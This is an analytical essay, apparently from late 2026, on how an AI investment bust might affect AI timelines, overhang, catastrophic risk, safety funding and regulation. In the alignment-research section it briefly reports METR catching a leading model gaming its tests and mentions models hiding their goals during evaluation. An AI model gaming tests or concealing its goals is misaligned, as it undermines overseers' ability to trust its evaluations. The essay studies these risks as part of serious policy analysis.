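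Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model for its users). The failures on inference would matter in a bust, because better inference code would let a developer short of chips serve the same customers with fewer of them and use the rest for research.

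OpenAI also asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to the best agents. The median answer was 40 percent. If output rises in proportion to staff, this implies that 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without them, a gain of about two-thirds in output per person. Researchers still complained about the agents' judgment and about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

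In October 2026 the news site Decrypt reported that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speedup in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. By late November, according to The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, was calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Google's view may therefore have changed within weeks.

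Google's October finding is what one would expect if compute limits research. Agents could then write nearly all the code without speeding anything up, because researchers would still be waiting for their experiments to finish. But the finding would also make sense if Google's agents were worse at research than its competitors'. Epoch AI judged in May that DeepMind was behind OpenAI and Anthropic in coding by AI agents. At Anthropic, Claude led 26 percent of AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February, by an index that relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Which explanation is right matters for a bust, because better agents wouldn't help much after a freeze if compute is the limit, but they might if the problem was Google's agents.

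The writer Ramez Naam thinks forecasters have greatly exaggerated what agents can do in real research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares OpenAI's and Google's internal figures with estimates derived from benchmarks. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark-based time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. His figures imply that OpenAI's agents can reliably do only research tasks that take a person about 12 minutes or less.

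This is a useful warning against treating week-long benchmark results as proof that AI can do a week of research. But the comparison also has problems, some of which Naam discusses. Some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible for anyone, and Anthropic, which has published less data, may be well ahead. Even unreliable agents can speed up research, since a researcher can start four of them on the same problem and keep the best result.

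Agents also use chips. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at list prices, and the heaviest users reached $23,000. At the median rate, a hypothetical 1,000 researchers working 250 days a year would use $600 million worth a year, just over 1 percent of the $50 billion that OpenAI had committed to spend on compute in 2026. Running the agents probably costs OpenAI less than the list price. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in early October that this use had recently been doubling about every month. Six more doublings would bring the annual total to about $38 billion, and agents would be competing with experiments for chips long before then.

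People or machines must also check what the agents produce. On October 7, 2026, OpenAI withdrew three of the mathematical manuscripts it had released the day before, because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. A computer can check a formal proof with little compute, but to check a new training method, a developer usually has to train a model with it, which takes more. Automated research therefore seems likely to loosen the limit on progress after a bust but not remove it. It would help most with methods that developers can test on small models, and least with those that work only at full scale.

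### Who would keep spending?

The hyperscalers would probably remain the largest buyers of chips. Even if chatbots lost money, Google and Meta would want chips for their recommender systems, which used about half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025 by outside estimates. Some demand for chips therefore doesn't depend on AGI or belief in it. But this demand is much smaller than demand in 2026, and the hyperscalers have little spare cash to buy more.

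Public money might keep one or two frontier developers going, but it could hardly keep the whole industry growing at its recent pace. *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025), a commentary from the British foreign-policy institute Chatham House, predicts that American AI companies will seek more military and intelligence work if consumer markets disappoint them. The Pentagon had already given contracts to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2025. Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on compute, which a rich government could afford if it thought the company vital to national security. Replacing the trillion dollars that hyperscalers may spend in 2027 would be much harder.

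Chatham House also expects American companies to raise their prices after a bust, perhaps so far that AI becomes too expensive to spread widely. This could happen if they have been selling below cost and investors stop covering the losses. But a glut of chips would push prices down, and competition from cheap Chinese models would make it hard to charge more for anything except the best systems.

### Would China take the lead?

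The commentary's main argument is that China would gain from an American bust. Both the state and private investors fund Chinese AI, and some of the work happens at universities, smaller firms and hedge funds. Chinese developers have favored small, cheap, open models over promises of a breakthrough. If American companies retreated to rich customers and government contracts, Chinese companies could sell to everyone else, especially in developing countries. Switching back would then be expensive for customers who had built Chinese AI into their power grids and telephone networks.

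Chatham House assumed in December 2025 that large language models were reaching a plateau, but progress in 2026 has made that assumption outdated. Its argument does not depend on a plateau, because a credit squeeze could also force American companies to retreat while their models were still improving.

China's own market is a better test of the claim that Chinese AI could outlast a crash. Shanghai's STAR 50 index had lost about 40 percent before the worst of the American sell-off, so Chinese shareholders were plainly not insulated. But the claim depends heavily on state funding, and the fall doesn't show that the Chinese state would stop paying. That leaves a weaker claim, that private funding in China can collapse as it can anywhere but public funding may hold up better.

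A shortage of chips holds China back more than share prices do. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China makes itself. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world.

Suppose the United States has 72 units of compute and China has 10, and China's supply doubles every year. If American companies bought no chips and lost 15 percent of their stock each year, China would pass them during the third year. If they only halved their spending, American compute would still grow by roughly 40 percent a year because chips keep improving, and China would take about six years to catch up. A glut of second-hand American chips could shorten that time if export rules allowed Chinese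 companies to buy or rent them.

China could gain ground in models much sooner than in chips. In October 2026, the best model with downloadable weights, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well on cybersecurity tests as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Matching a result usually takes less compute than achieving it first. If a bust stalled American developers for a year, Chinese developers could plausibly catch up, but they would then have to find the next advance themselves, with far fewer chips for experiments.

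## Does a delay make catastrophe less likely?

A bust that delayed advanced AI would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 2035, unless it also made AI much more dangerous. Whether it would lower the chance that AI ever causes a catastrophe depends mostly on whether AI that arrives later is safer. The risk has two parts:

risk by a date = chance that advanced AI arrives by then × chance of a catastrophe if it arrives

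Advanced AI here means systems that could kill people on a huge scale or permanently take control from them. The chance of a catastrophe if such systems arrive is the conditional risk. With illustrative numbers, a bust might change the estimates like this:

| | Without a bust | After a bust |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI arrives by 2035 | 70% | 50% |
| Advanced AI ever arrives | 95% | 93% |
| Conditional risk | 20% | 18% |
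| Catastrophe by 2035 | 14% | 9% |
| Catastrophe at any time | 19% | About 17% |

A delay slightly lowers the chance that advanced AI ever arrives, because it leaves more time for governments to agree on a lasting ban or for something like a nuclear war to end the research.

Most of the fall in risk by 2035 comes from the delay. If the conditional risk had stayed at 20 percent, the risk by 2035 would still have fallen from 14 to 10 percent, but the risk of a catastrophe ever happening would have fallen only from 19 to 18.6 percent.

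The two estimates can also move in opposite directions. If the bust raises the conditional risk from 20 to 22 percent, the risk by 2035 still falls, from 14 to 11 percent, but the risk at any time rises from 19 to about 20.5 percent. With these arrival figures, the bust raises the risk at any time if it pushes the conditional risk above 20.4 percent, and raises the risk by 2035 only if it pushes the conditional risk above 28 percent.

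Using one conditional risk for every arrival date is a simplification. If advanced AI arrives by 2035 even though companies have bought few new chips, the most likely reason is that AI systems learned to improve themselves quickly on existing chips. People would have little time to react to such fast progress, so AI that arrives early despite a bust may be more dangerous than average.

### How much safer could a few years make AI?

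Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects people to lose control of AI soon unless something slows the companies down, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that a delay gives society "more time to prepare" and to solve the problems that superintelligence brings. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the plan Kokotajlo was presenting, wanted to stretch the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, rather than a single year. Both were arguing for a deliberate slowdown, in which governments would know why they were waiting. A bust would also give governments time, but it would not come with a plan for using it.

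Safety researchers could use a delay to find better ways of checking what an AI system is trying to do. Legislatures often need years to pass a law, and a new regulator needs more years to hire people who can test a model. Ordinary users and businesses would also get used to the AI they already had, and might learn where it fails before more capable systems arrived. But *What Happens If We Have Another AI Winter?* doubts that people worried about AI could use the time well if they had lost credibility because of failed predictions.

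How far the conditional risk falls depends on how quickly safety work reduces it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses a model in which the chance of catastrophe at launch declines at a steady relative rate as safety work advances. For a conditional risk that starts at 20 percent, a three-year delay would have these effects:

| Share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year | Conditional risk after three more years |
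|---|---|
| 1% | 19.4% |
| 3.5% | 18.0% |
| 10% | 14.6% |
| 30% | 6.9% |

The fall from 20 to 18 percent in the first example therefore assumes fairly slow safety progress. Nobody knows the real rate. Someone who thinks researchers are close to solving the main problems should expect a much larger benefit from the same delay.

Bostrom, a philosopher known for early work on superintelligence, asked when people alive today should want it launched if they hope to live long and well. In his calculation, waiting has a downside because about 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence might cure many of the causes. Long waits make sense mainly when safety progress is moderately slow. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting usually gains too little. The deaths affect whether a delay is desirable, but not the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.

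The timing of the delay also matters in Bostrom's model. For many settings, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. *Cruxes for overhang*, an AI Impacts essay about what happens when a restriction on AI development ends, gives a reason to prefer a late pause. Shortly before AI becomes dangerous, researchers have more powerful models to study and a clearer idea of what the dangerous ones will look like.

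A bust is unlikely to come when it would reduce risk most. If dangerous AI is 15 years away, a bust in 2027 could delay it by years, but safety researchers would spend the early part of that period studying systems that may resemble it only slightly. If it is 18 months away, every extra month is valuable, but a bust would add few months because developers already have most of the chips they need.

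A lasting slowdown would be more useful than a temporary stop. If AI's time horizon doubled every 14 months instead of every seven, developers would spend twice as long at every level of ability, including the levels just short of danger, when researchers can best use the extra time.

### Safety work when money is short

Safety researchers at AI companies can study unreleased models. But their work costs money, uses chips that could be serving customers, and rarely brings in revenue. A company that needs to save cash quickly would be tempted to cut it.

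Even a modest cut could cancel the benefit of a delay. Suppose dangerous AI is five years away and a developer does 100 units of safety work a year, so it will do 500 units in time. A bust adds two years, but the company halves its safety budget. It then does 50 units a year for seven years, or 350 in all. The cut that exactly cancels the extra time is

break-even cut = delay ÷ (original time + delay)

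which is 2 ÷ 7, or about 29 percent. If a bust adds only six months to the five years, a cut of just 9 percent is enough.

The formula treats all safety work as equally useful, but the work that matters most for catastrophic risk is research on dangers that no current product poses, such as a future model hiding its goals during tests. Managers would find this research easier to cut, because companies have commercial reasons to keep the work that stops AI agents from deleting customers' files or leaking their data.

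On the other hand, losing company staff may do less harm than one would expect from the numbers. A podcast summary by Reed on the Effective Altruism Forum includes the view that each additional alignment researcher inside an AI company now achieves less than the one before, and that such researchers should move to governments or independent nonprofits. If so, layoffs could move some of them to more useful jobs, as long as those organizations still have money to hire them.

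A company close to bankruptcy also has a financial reason to take risks. Suppose it owes $10 billion, and a careful plan would leave it with $9 billion. The lenders would take all of that, leaving the shareholders nothing. A rushed plan has a 20 percent chance of leaving the company with $20 billion and an 80 percent chance of leaving it with $1 billion. On average the rushed plan produces only $4.8 billion, but the shareholders will prefer it because it gives them a one-in-five chance of keeping $10 billion. If it fails, the lenders will bear most of the loss.

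An AI developer short of money might rush to release a model before finishing its safety tests, or give an agent more access to customers' systems than it otherwise would. Lenders could try to forbid this in their contracts, but few know how to judge a safety test.

In late 2026 this incentive was strongest at the neoclouds, which don't train frontier models. OpenAI still had plenty of cash, and Google could lose a lot of money without going bankrupt. So a short bust would probably not make the leading developers desperate, but a long one might, particularly OpenAI, because of its promises to buy compute.

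Bankruptcies could also reduce the pressure to race. A commenter on *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* expects companies such as Google to survive and take their pick of failed competitors' researchers and almost-finished data centers. Two or three surviving developers could agree on safety tests more easily than ten, and each would have less reason to fear that a competitor would soon overtake it.

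But a slowdown could shrink the leading developer's lead, because it might have to stop training larger models while surviving rivals could still copy its earlier results. If its lead fell from a year to two months, it could no longer spend three months on extra tests and remain ahead. AI Impacts counts the loss of this lead as a separate harm of restricting training, even when no burst of progress follows.

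### What if progress catches up?

A delay would be worth much less if it ended in a burst of rapid progress. Researchers call the unused room for such a burst an overhang. AI Impacts measures it by how much a leading developer could quickly scale up its training runs if it wanted to and the rules allowed. In an essay mainly about laws that cap training compute, AI Impacts argues that a cap would lead to faster progress later only if it ended suddenly and developers could then return to roughly where they would have been without it.

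AI Impacts compares two simple models of what happens after a pause. In the old-rate model, progress resumes at its previous speed, so a two-year pause delays every later milestone by two years. In the catch-up model, developers soon return to AI's underlying trend once they can train large models again.

Suppose that a bust stops all progress from the start of 2027 to the start of 2029. (A real bust would only slow it.) If capability is measured in years of progress at the boom's pace, the two models give:

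| Start of year | No bust | Old-rate model | Catch-up model, with one year to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2029 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2030 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2033 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

If AI becomes dangerous at level 3, that happens in 2032 under the old-rate model, two years later than without a bust. Under the catch-up model it happens in 2030, the same year as without a bust, but developers have made three years of progress in the previous 12 months, so safety researchers have had almost no time to study the intermediate AI systems.

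A full catch-up could therefore raise both estimates of risk. In the first example, the chance of advanced AI by 2035 would return to about 70 percent. If the rushed final stretch raised the conditional risk to 22 percent, the risk by 2035 would be 15.4 percent, compared with 14 percent without the bust.

AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere between the models but doesn't know where. One way to narrow it down is to ask how good a model the size of GPT-4 would have been if trained in 2018. If it would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, compute matters most, and a developer whose funding returned could jump ahead by buying or renting more chips. If it would have been much worse, developers also needed the methods and experience they gained after 2018.

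Researchers can test this on a small scale by training models of the same size with old and new methods. The gains from better data that Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han found suggest that the 2018 model would have been considerably worse. But that doesn't rule out catching up, because researchers could keep improving their methods during a pause. It would also help to know how much a developer learns from each increase in scale. AI Impacts argues that a training run of 10²⁸ arithmetic operations would go better if the developer had done one a tenth as large the year before, but it doesn't know how much better.

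Several feedback loops make a full catch-up even less likely. AI tools speed up research, sales of each model help pay for the next, and conversations with users provide data. A developer that pauses and restarts in 2029 would lack some of the tools, revenue and data that two more years of the boom would have given it.

The first large training runs of the recovery after a bust would give the clearest evidence of which model is right. They would support the catch-up model if AI systems trained on newly available compute soon returned to the pre-bust trend, and the old-rate model if each increase in scale brought new engineering problems and progress resumed at its old pace. One latecomer catching up with the leaders would prove little, because it could copy their work.

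A bust should leave a smaller overhang than a legal cap. Under a cap, companies could keep building data centers for other uses, and a court ruling or a change of government might suddenly free those chips for training. In a bust, companies buy fewer chips, and chip makers may cancel new factories. AI Impacts notes that the overhang argument doesn't apply when a slowdown comes from a higher cost of compute, which is close to what happens when lenders raise their rates. Untested ideas and half-built data centers could still make the recovery faster than the old-rate model predicts. So could a crash program paid for by a government alarmed by a foreign competitor's success.

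### Would today's safety research still apply?

Extra years also help less if researchers spend them studying the wrong kind of AI. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, is now mostly about language models. If a later boom were based on a different kind of AI, some of this work might be useless.

*The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* claims that language models can't be a quick path to AGI if they are a bubble, but its own definition of a bubble doesn't support this. The post defines a bubble only as AI companies being unable to earn enough to justify their investments, which could happen even if their technology does lead to AGI. The post's advice is still useful if a bust happens because the methods have stalled.

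The post argues that the misbehavior of today's AI systems is the alignment problem already happening, and it advises people who work on AI safety to point to it. Recommender systems, for example, exploit people's cognitive weaknesses while pursuing a simple goal. Any AI trained by any method to get a high score may find ways of getting it that its developers didn't want, and METR has already caught a leading model doing this on its tests. Research on that tendency should carry over well to other kinds of AI, but tools that monitor a model's written reasoning would be much less useful for an AI that doesn't reason in words.

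Some researchers are working on theory that doesn't depend on today's models. Reed's page describes Resolution, a project that would use mathematical models and scaled-down experiments to study problems that appear only in AI more capable than people. One aim is to show, for instance, that one family of algorithms can handle a particular obstacle while another fails. Such results could apply to several kinds of AI, but only if the theorists have guessed correctly what those systems will have in common.

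Suppose researchers have done eight years of work on language models and would do two more before dangerous AI arrives, for a total of ten. Then the methods stall, and dangerous AI of a different kind arrives after 15 years instead of two. Only 30 percent of the work on language models carries over. If researchers recognize the new method immediately, they will have the equivalent of 17.4 years of relevant work:

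8 × 0.3 + 15 = 17.4

If they recognize it only four years before the end, they will have spent another 11 years on language models:

(8 + 11) × 0.3 + 4 = 9.7

In that case the additional 13 years have brought no benefit. According to the post, researchers should work out why language models fell short of AGI, if they do, so that people can better judge the next promising method. In this example, doing so early could be worth several years of other research. The post also predicts that language models will remain available as tools for alignment work, which would make them useful even if the field stopped studying them.

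A complete change of method looks less likely now than when the post described the best language models as improving only slowly. Time horizons grew much faster in 2026 than under the old trend, so if the boom resumed after a credit squeeze, it would probably still build on language models, and most of the existing safety research would still apply.

Even a long delay would not remove the risk. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces interviews with people who remain worried about AI, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Kokotajlo and Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board. There are good reasons to treat the risk as urgent even if advanced AI is 30 years away. Bostrom puts the average remaining life expectancy of people alive today at about 40 years, so most could expect to live to see it. Backpropagation took 26 years to lead to AlexNet, and safety methods might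 take as long. Someone confident of having 30 years could reasonably spend more of that time on training students and basic theory, and less on emergency plans.

### Models that already exist

A delay in future AI wouldn't remove the models people already have. Some of these have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. A developer can close the account of a customer who misuses a private model, but it can't take back weights that thousands of people have copied. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. A commenter on AI Impacts' essay estimates that GPT-4 needed about 10,000 chips to train and about eight to run.

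In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Raschka measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a general index. On December 3, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models could complete. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a longer lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. All these figures leave out closed models that companies haven't released, so the true lag is probably longer.

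If a bust stopped the leading developers from improving their models, open models could keep catching up. At the current lag, anyone might be able to download a model as good at hacking as today's best public one by the middle of 2027. That would take longer if the bust also hurt the companies that train open models, or if those companies stopped giving their models away.

Criminals already use these models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on November 24 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that the attackers combine cheap open models, or illegally resold access to closed ones, with software originally written to test companies' defenses. The software lets AI agents search for weaknesses quickly, cheaply and continuously. As recently as November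 3, experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the number of newly discovered flaws, though the agency's head had predicted an unprecedented rise in incidents, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

The NCSC also gave reasons not to exaggerate the danger. The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, their activity was easy to detect, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of it. Lambert (2026), who writes about open models, reached a similar view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* Lambert had argued that releasing the weights of Anthropic's powerful Claude Mythos in April would have sped up attacks without causing a disaster. After a wave of serious software flaws came to light in October, Lambert largely kept to that view but admitted being nervous about it. Researchers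 at Epoch AI had used the open model GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from visitors using Firefox. An attacker would still need to take other steps to do real harm, such as getting people to visit the site.

Stolen files and crashed websites are far less severe than mass death or a permanent loss of human control, so existing models probably add little to catastrophic risk. But a bust does not remove whatever risk they add. If existing models have a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2035, independently of future AI, the total risk in the first example falls from about 15 to about 10 percent instead of from 14 to 9.

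That 1 percent could also grow without any new models. Reed's page describes a "product overhang," in which people could spend years learning to get more out of existing AI even if all new training stopped. Attackers, too, can keep improving the software around a model they have already downloaded. The NCSC warned that future versions might be harder to detect. A glut of cheap chips after a bust would let attackers run more agents for the same money, while companies trying to save cash might put off the security work that stops them.

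## What would a crash do to the people and policies meant to reduce the risk?

A delay makes AI safer only if people use the extra time well, and a crash would also hurt those best placed to do so. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, raised this problem in 2024. A 50 percent fall in AI shares might make him expect transformative AI a couple of years later but would hardly change his view of how much money and effort should go into AI safety. He was more concerned that donors would lose money just as the public stopped listening to warnings.

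Todd reasoned that many donors to AI safety own shares in AI companies, and that a crash would probably come when their other investments, including cryptocurrency, were falling too. Charities would cut projects, and the resulting low morale would lead to quarrels and bad press. People who had warned loudly about AI would look like alarmists who had fallen for a bubble, and new policies might be harder to pass for some years. Todd expected many people to react this way but didn't think they would be right to.

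### Should safety donors own AI shares?

Todd's one consolation was that if a crash also slows AI down, donors lose money when the need is less urgent. Some donors buy AI shares for this reason. This strategy, known as mission hedging, means choosing investments that pay most when a cause most needs money.

Suppose a foundation has $100 million, and AI is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly. AI shares would be worth $150 million in the fast case and $50 million in the slow one, while bonds would be worth $100 million in both. If a dollar does three times as much good when AI advances quickly, then

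good done with shares = ½ × 150 × 3 + ½ × 50 × 1 = 250

good done with bonds = ½ × 100 × 3 + ½ × 100 × 1 = 200

The shares do 25 percent more good than the bonds, although the foundation has the same amount of money on average either way. But if a dollar does three times as much good when AI advances slowly, the shares score 150 and the bonds still score 200. One commenter on Todd's essay held roughly this second view, arguing that people who are very pessimistic about controlling AI should plan for the case in which a crash gives them more time, and own investments that rise when AI shares fall.

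Mission hedging also depends on AI shares rising and falling with AI progress, and in the autumn of 2026 they didn't. Nvidia lost almost half its value in the same season that METR found Anthropic's research speeding up. A donor who owned Nvidia as a hedge had less money to give and no extra time to reduce the risk.

Another commenter objected that the practice creates a conflict of interest, and compared it to climate donors investing in oil companies. A donor who hopes to sell AI shares for a fortune in the 2030s has a reason to believe that dangerous AI is far away and to oppose a pause that would lower their price. Putting the shares in a charitable account would remove the private gain, but some of the bias would remain because people also enjoy the prospect of giving away a billion dollars.

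Todd shared the worry but thought selling would cost too much. If AI companies grew from 5 percent of the stock market's value to 50 percent, a donor who tracked the whole market would end up with 90 percent less money than one who held only AI shares. The commenter answered that the gains from AI shares might arrive only months before a catastrophe, too late to spend. Todd's calculation also assumes that the last billion would be as useful as the first, which is doubtful for a field that already struggles to spend what it has.

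### How exposed are safety funders?

In early 2025, Todd estimated that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from one source, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, directs most of that money and supplied about 80 percent of many safety organizations' budgets. The couple were also early investors in Anthropic. They moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so they wouldn't profit personally, according to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

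Anthropic's public offering could bring the field far more money and make it more dependent on one company's share price. The company's seven founders say they will give away 80 percent of their shares, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offering price of $83. When the price fell by about $8 on the second day of trading, the pledge lost about $11 billion in value. By comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion to all its causes since 2014.

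Many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees also plan to give, but Pollard reports that they can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Anthropic matches employees' gifts of shares with its own shares, so a crash before then would reduce the value of both the gift and the match. The founders' pledges aren't legally binding, and much of the money may go to global health or animal welfare rather than AI safety.

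Even so, a crash could destroy much of this wealth without reducing current safety budgets. If Anthropic's shares fell to half the offering price, the founders' pledge would still be worth $56 billion. One percent of that is $560 million, four times what Coefficient Giving's technical safety team gave away in 2025. That team had only three people investigating grants. Julian Hazell, who works at Coefficient Giving, estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide seriously evaluate AI safety grants. For the next year or two, a shortage of evaluators may limit grants more than the share price does.

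Coefficient Giving now invites outside donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year to join its funds, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* This could get new money to good projects sooner, but it would leave more of the field dependent on one organization's judgment.

The greater danger is to organizations that hire staff before the money arrives. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which drew on the fortune of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, promised large sums to safety projects, and some people left their jobs to start new organizations. A few months later Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed, leaving more applicants competing for about as much money as there had been before the fund's promises. Anthropic is a real business with large revenues, but a safety group that relied on Anthropic's share price to sign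 a five-year lease would be taking a similar risk.

The money may already affect what safety groups say. In November 2026, a varied group of critics signed the MisAnthropic Statement, which accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to gain power. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes one signatory, the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, as saying that numerous safety groups privately agreed but feared that signing would harm their relationships or future funding. Hendrycks didn't name the groups and has a side in the dispute. But his account fits the conflict-of-interest objection and extends it from donors to the people who hope for their grants. A fall in Anthropic's shares would cost such groups money but also leave them with less to lose by criticizing the company.

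### Credibility that rests on being early

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues in *Bubble Politics* that a crash could make politicians less willing to listen to safety advocates, even if it didn't affect the advocates' budgets. Experts on advanced AI won politicians' attention largely by being right that AI would progress faster than most people expected, so they had strong reason to emphasize the most impressive test results and the biggest investments. If politicians come to believe that a bubble has burst, they will remember that these experts told them to expect the opposite.

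Leicht thinks this could happen while AI is doing well, because many investments depend on futures that can't all happen. If half of investors bet that every country will build its own data centers, and the other half bet that a few countries will serve the whole world, one group must lose, however useful AI turns out to be. Its losses could start a wider sell-off, which newspapers would describe as the end of the AI boom.

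A crash would hurt policies as well as individual experts. Policies that favor AI companies, such as quick permits for data centers, would be harder to defend. Policies against catastrophic risks would be too, because politicians have to believe in rapid AI progress to support them. Populists who want to punish technology companies would find it easier to ignore anyone who took AI seriously.

Leicht thinks it is too late for experts to protect themselves by adding public doubts to their forecasts, because sceptics would quote those doubts as proof that the collapse had begun. Leicht advises people known for bold predictions to keep quiet for a while after a crash and return when interest revives. An expert who tells politicians "I never said share prices wouldn't fall" may be correct, but will only remind them of the earlier enthusiasm. Leicht also wants policy experts to rely less on the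 success of consumer products, partly because some of the greatest dangers may come from models that companies use only internally.

That last suggestion is sound whatever happens to share prices. Keeping quiet is riskier, because if a crash makes politicians willing to pass new rules, the people who know most about the dangers would be absent when they could do the most good. Silence would also look evasive to anyone who had relied on their forecasts. An adviser who told a senator to expect superintelligence by 2028 probably owes the senator a short explanation if it doesn't arrive, even if a public campaign of explanations would be unwise.

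### Which decisions depend on a bubble?

Some safety researchers see no point in asking whether AI is in a bubble. One who studies how neural networks work internally wrote on the forum LessWrong that the answer would change nothing, because they were already working about as fast as possible and would do the same work if superintelligence were ten years away instead of two.

A user called leogao replied with a list of decisions that do depend on it:

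- whether to spend time on learning skills and on projects that take years to pay off
- whether to expect AGI to resemble current models
- how quickly to give money away
- how much to invest in shares rather than bonds, and how much to save for a period without work
- whether employees of AI companies should sell their shares
- how strongly to tell politicians and the public that AGI is near

leogao expected that people who had predicted imminent AGI would look worse after a crash than if they had got the date wrong in normal times. leogao also expected opinion to swing from treating AGI as inevitable to treating it as impossible, and many people to go along with the change.

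Whether someone needs to guess about timelines can depend on their circumstances. A specialist with a secure salary may do best to spend the next year the same way whether timelines are short or long, but a funder choosing between a six-month project and a six-year doctorate has to guess. Deciding whether to save money or spend it now is hard because people with cash would be better off in a crash, but money saved for the 2030s would do nothing to reduce the risk if superintelligence arrived first.

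### Is a crash the best chance for binding rules?

Remmelt Ellen expects a crash to help people trying to reduce AI risk. Ellen thinks AI companies can block regulation because they are rich and politicians admire them. After a crash, their executives would be busy saving their businesses, journalists would turn on them, and the public would be angry about the wasted money. For a short time, campaigners could win limits on computing power, bans on taking people's data without permission, protection for workers, and liability for harmful products.

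Ellen admits that rules aimed specifically at AGI would become harder to pass, because people would doubt that AGI was possible. But the coalition would consist of groups with other complaints, such as environmentalists, artists and people who fight disinformation, and they could still agree on rules that made large general-purpose models difficult to develop. Ellen wants donors to fund this movement in advance, outside the existing AI safety organizations, many of whose members have tried to influence AI companies from within.

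The usual alternative is to wait for a "warning shot", an accident frightening enough to force politicians to act. Ellen dislikes that plan because nobody can predict when one will happen, and AI capable of causing it may already be too powerful to restrict easily. Governments might also respond by paying the same companies to build supposedly safer systems.

A crash could have that result too. One commenter told Ellen that the American government would probably rescue AI companies to keep ahead of China. Ellen disagreed, but offered to reconsider if federal support approached the $280 billion of the 2022 CHIPS Act. Howell compares the AI industry to the banks of 2008, which told governments they were too big to fail. In *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, urges lawmakers to prepare now to refuse requests for bailouts.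 A government that rescued a developer could demand safety tests in return, but it would also gain a financial interest in the developer's success.

### What happened after earlier crashes?

After the dot-com crash, Congress passed strict new rules, but they mostly dealt with accounting rather than the internet. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 made executives personally answerable for their companies' accounts. Only three members of Congress voted against it. Congress was responding to frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecom company WorldCom, and it acted more than two years after share prices had peaked.

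Efforts to regulate the technology itself weakened. In May 2000 the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, asked Congress for a law on online privacy. By October 2001 its new chairman thought such a law was premature. The following month Congress renewed a ban on new taxes on internet access. A change of president and the attacks of September 11 also help explain this. But the episode fits Todd's prediction better than Ellen's, because Congress passed the law that angry investors wanted but not the online privacy law the commission had requested.

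The cryptocurrency crash of 2022 gives Ellen more support. In June 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued two of the largest exchanges, Binance and Coinbase. The European Union adopted a broad set of rules for the industry the same year. It could act quickly because it had proposed the rules in 2020 and negotiators had agreed on the main points before FTX failed.

In the United States, Congress had no such law ready, and the industry recovered before it could pass one. Crypto companies and investors financed political groups that spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections. The regulator dropped its case against Coinbase in February 2025, and that July President Trump signed a law on digital currencies that the industry had supported. American campaigners therefore had roughly two years, which fits Ellen's claim that the opportunity would be short and supports Ellen's advice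 to prepare early. In Europe, though, a finished draft law was the most helpful preparation, rather than a protest movement.

### Politics before the sell-off of 2026

AI companies had lost political influence before their shares fell. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, found that the fund had received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, while funds that support AI safety had become a major force in the elections. That quarter ended six days before Nvidia's record high, so a crash can't have caused either change.

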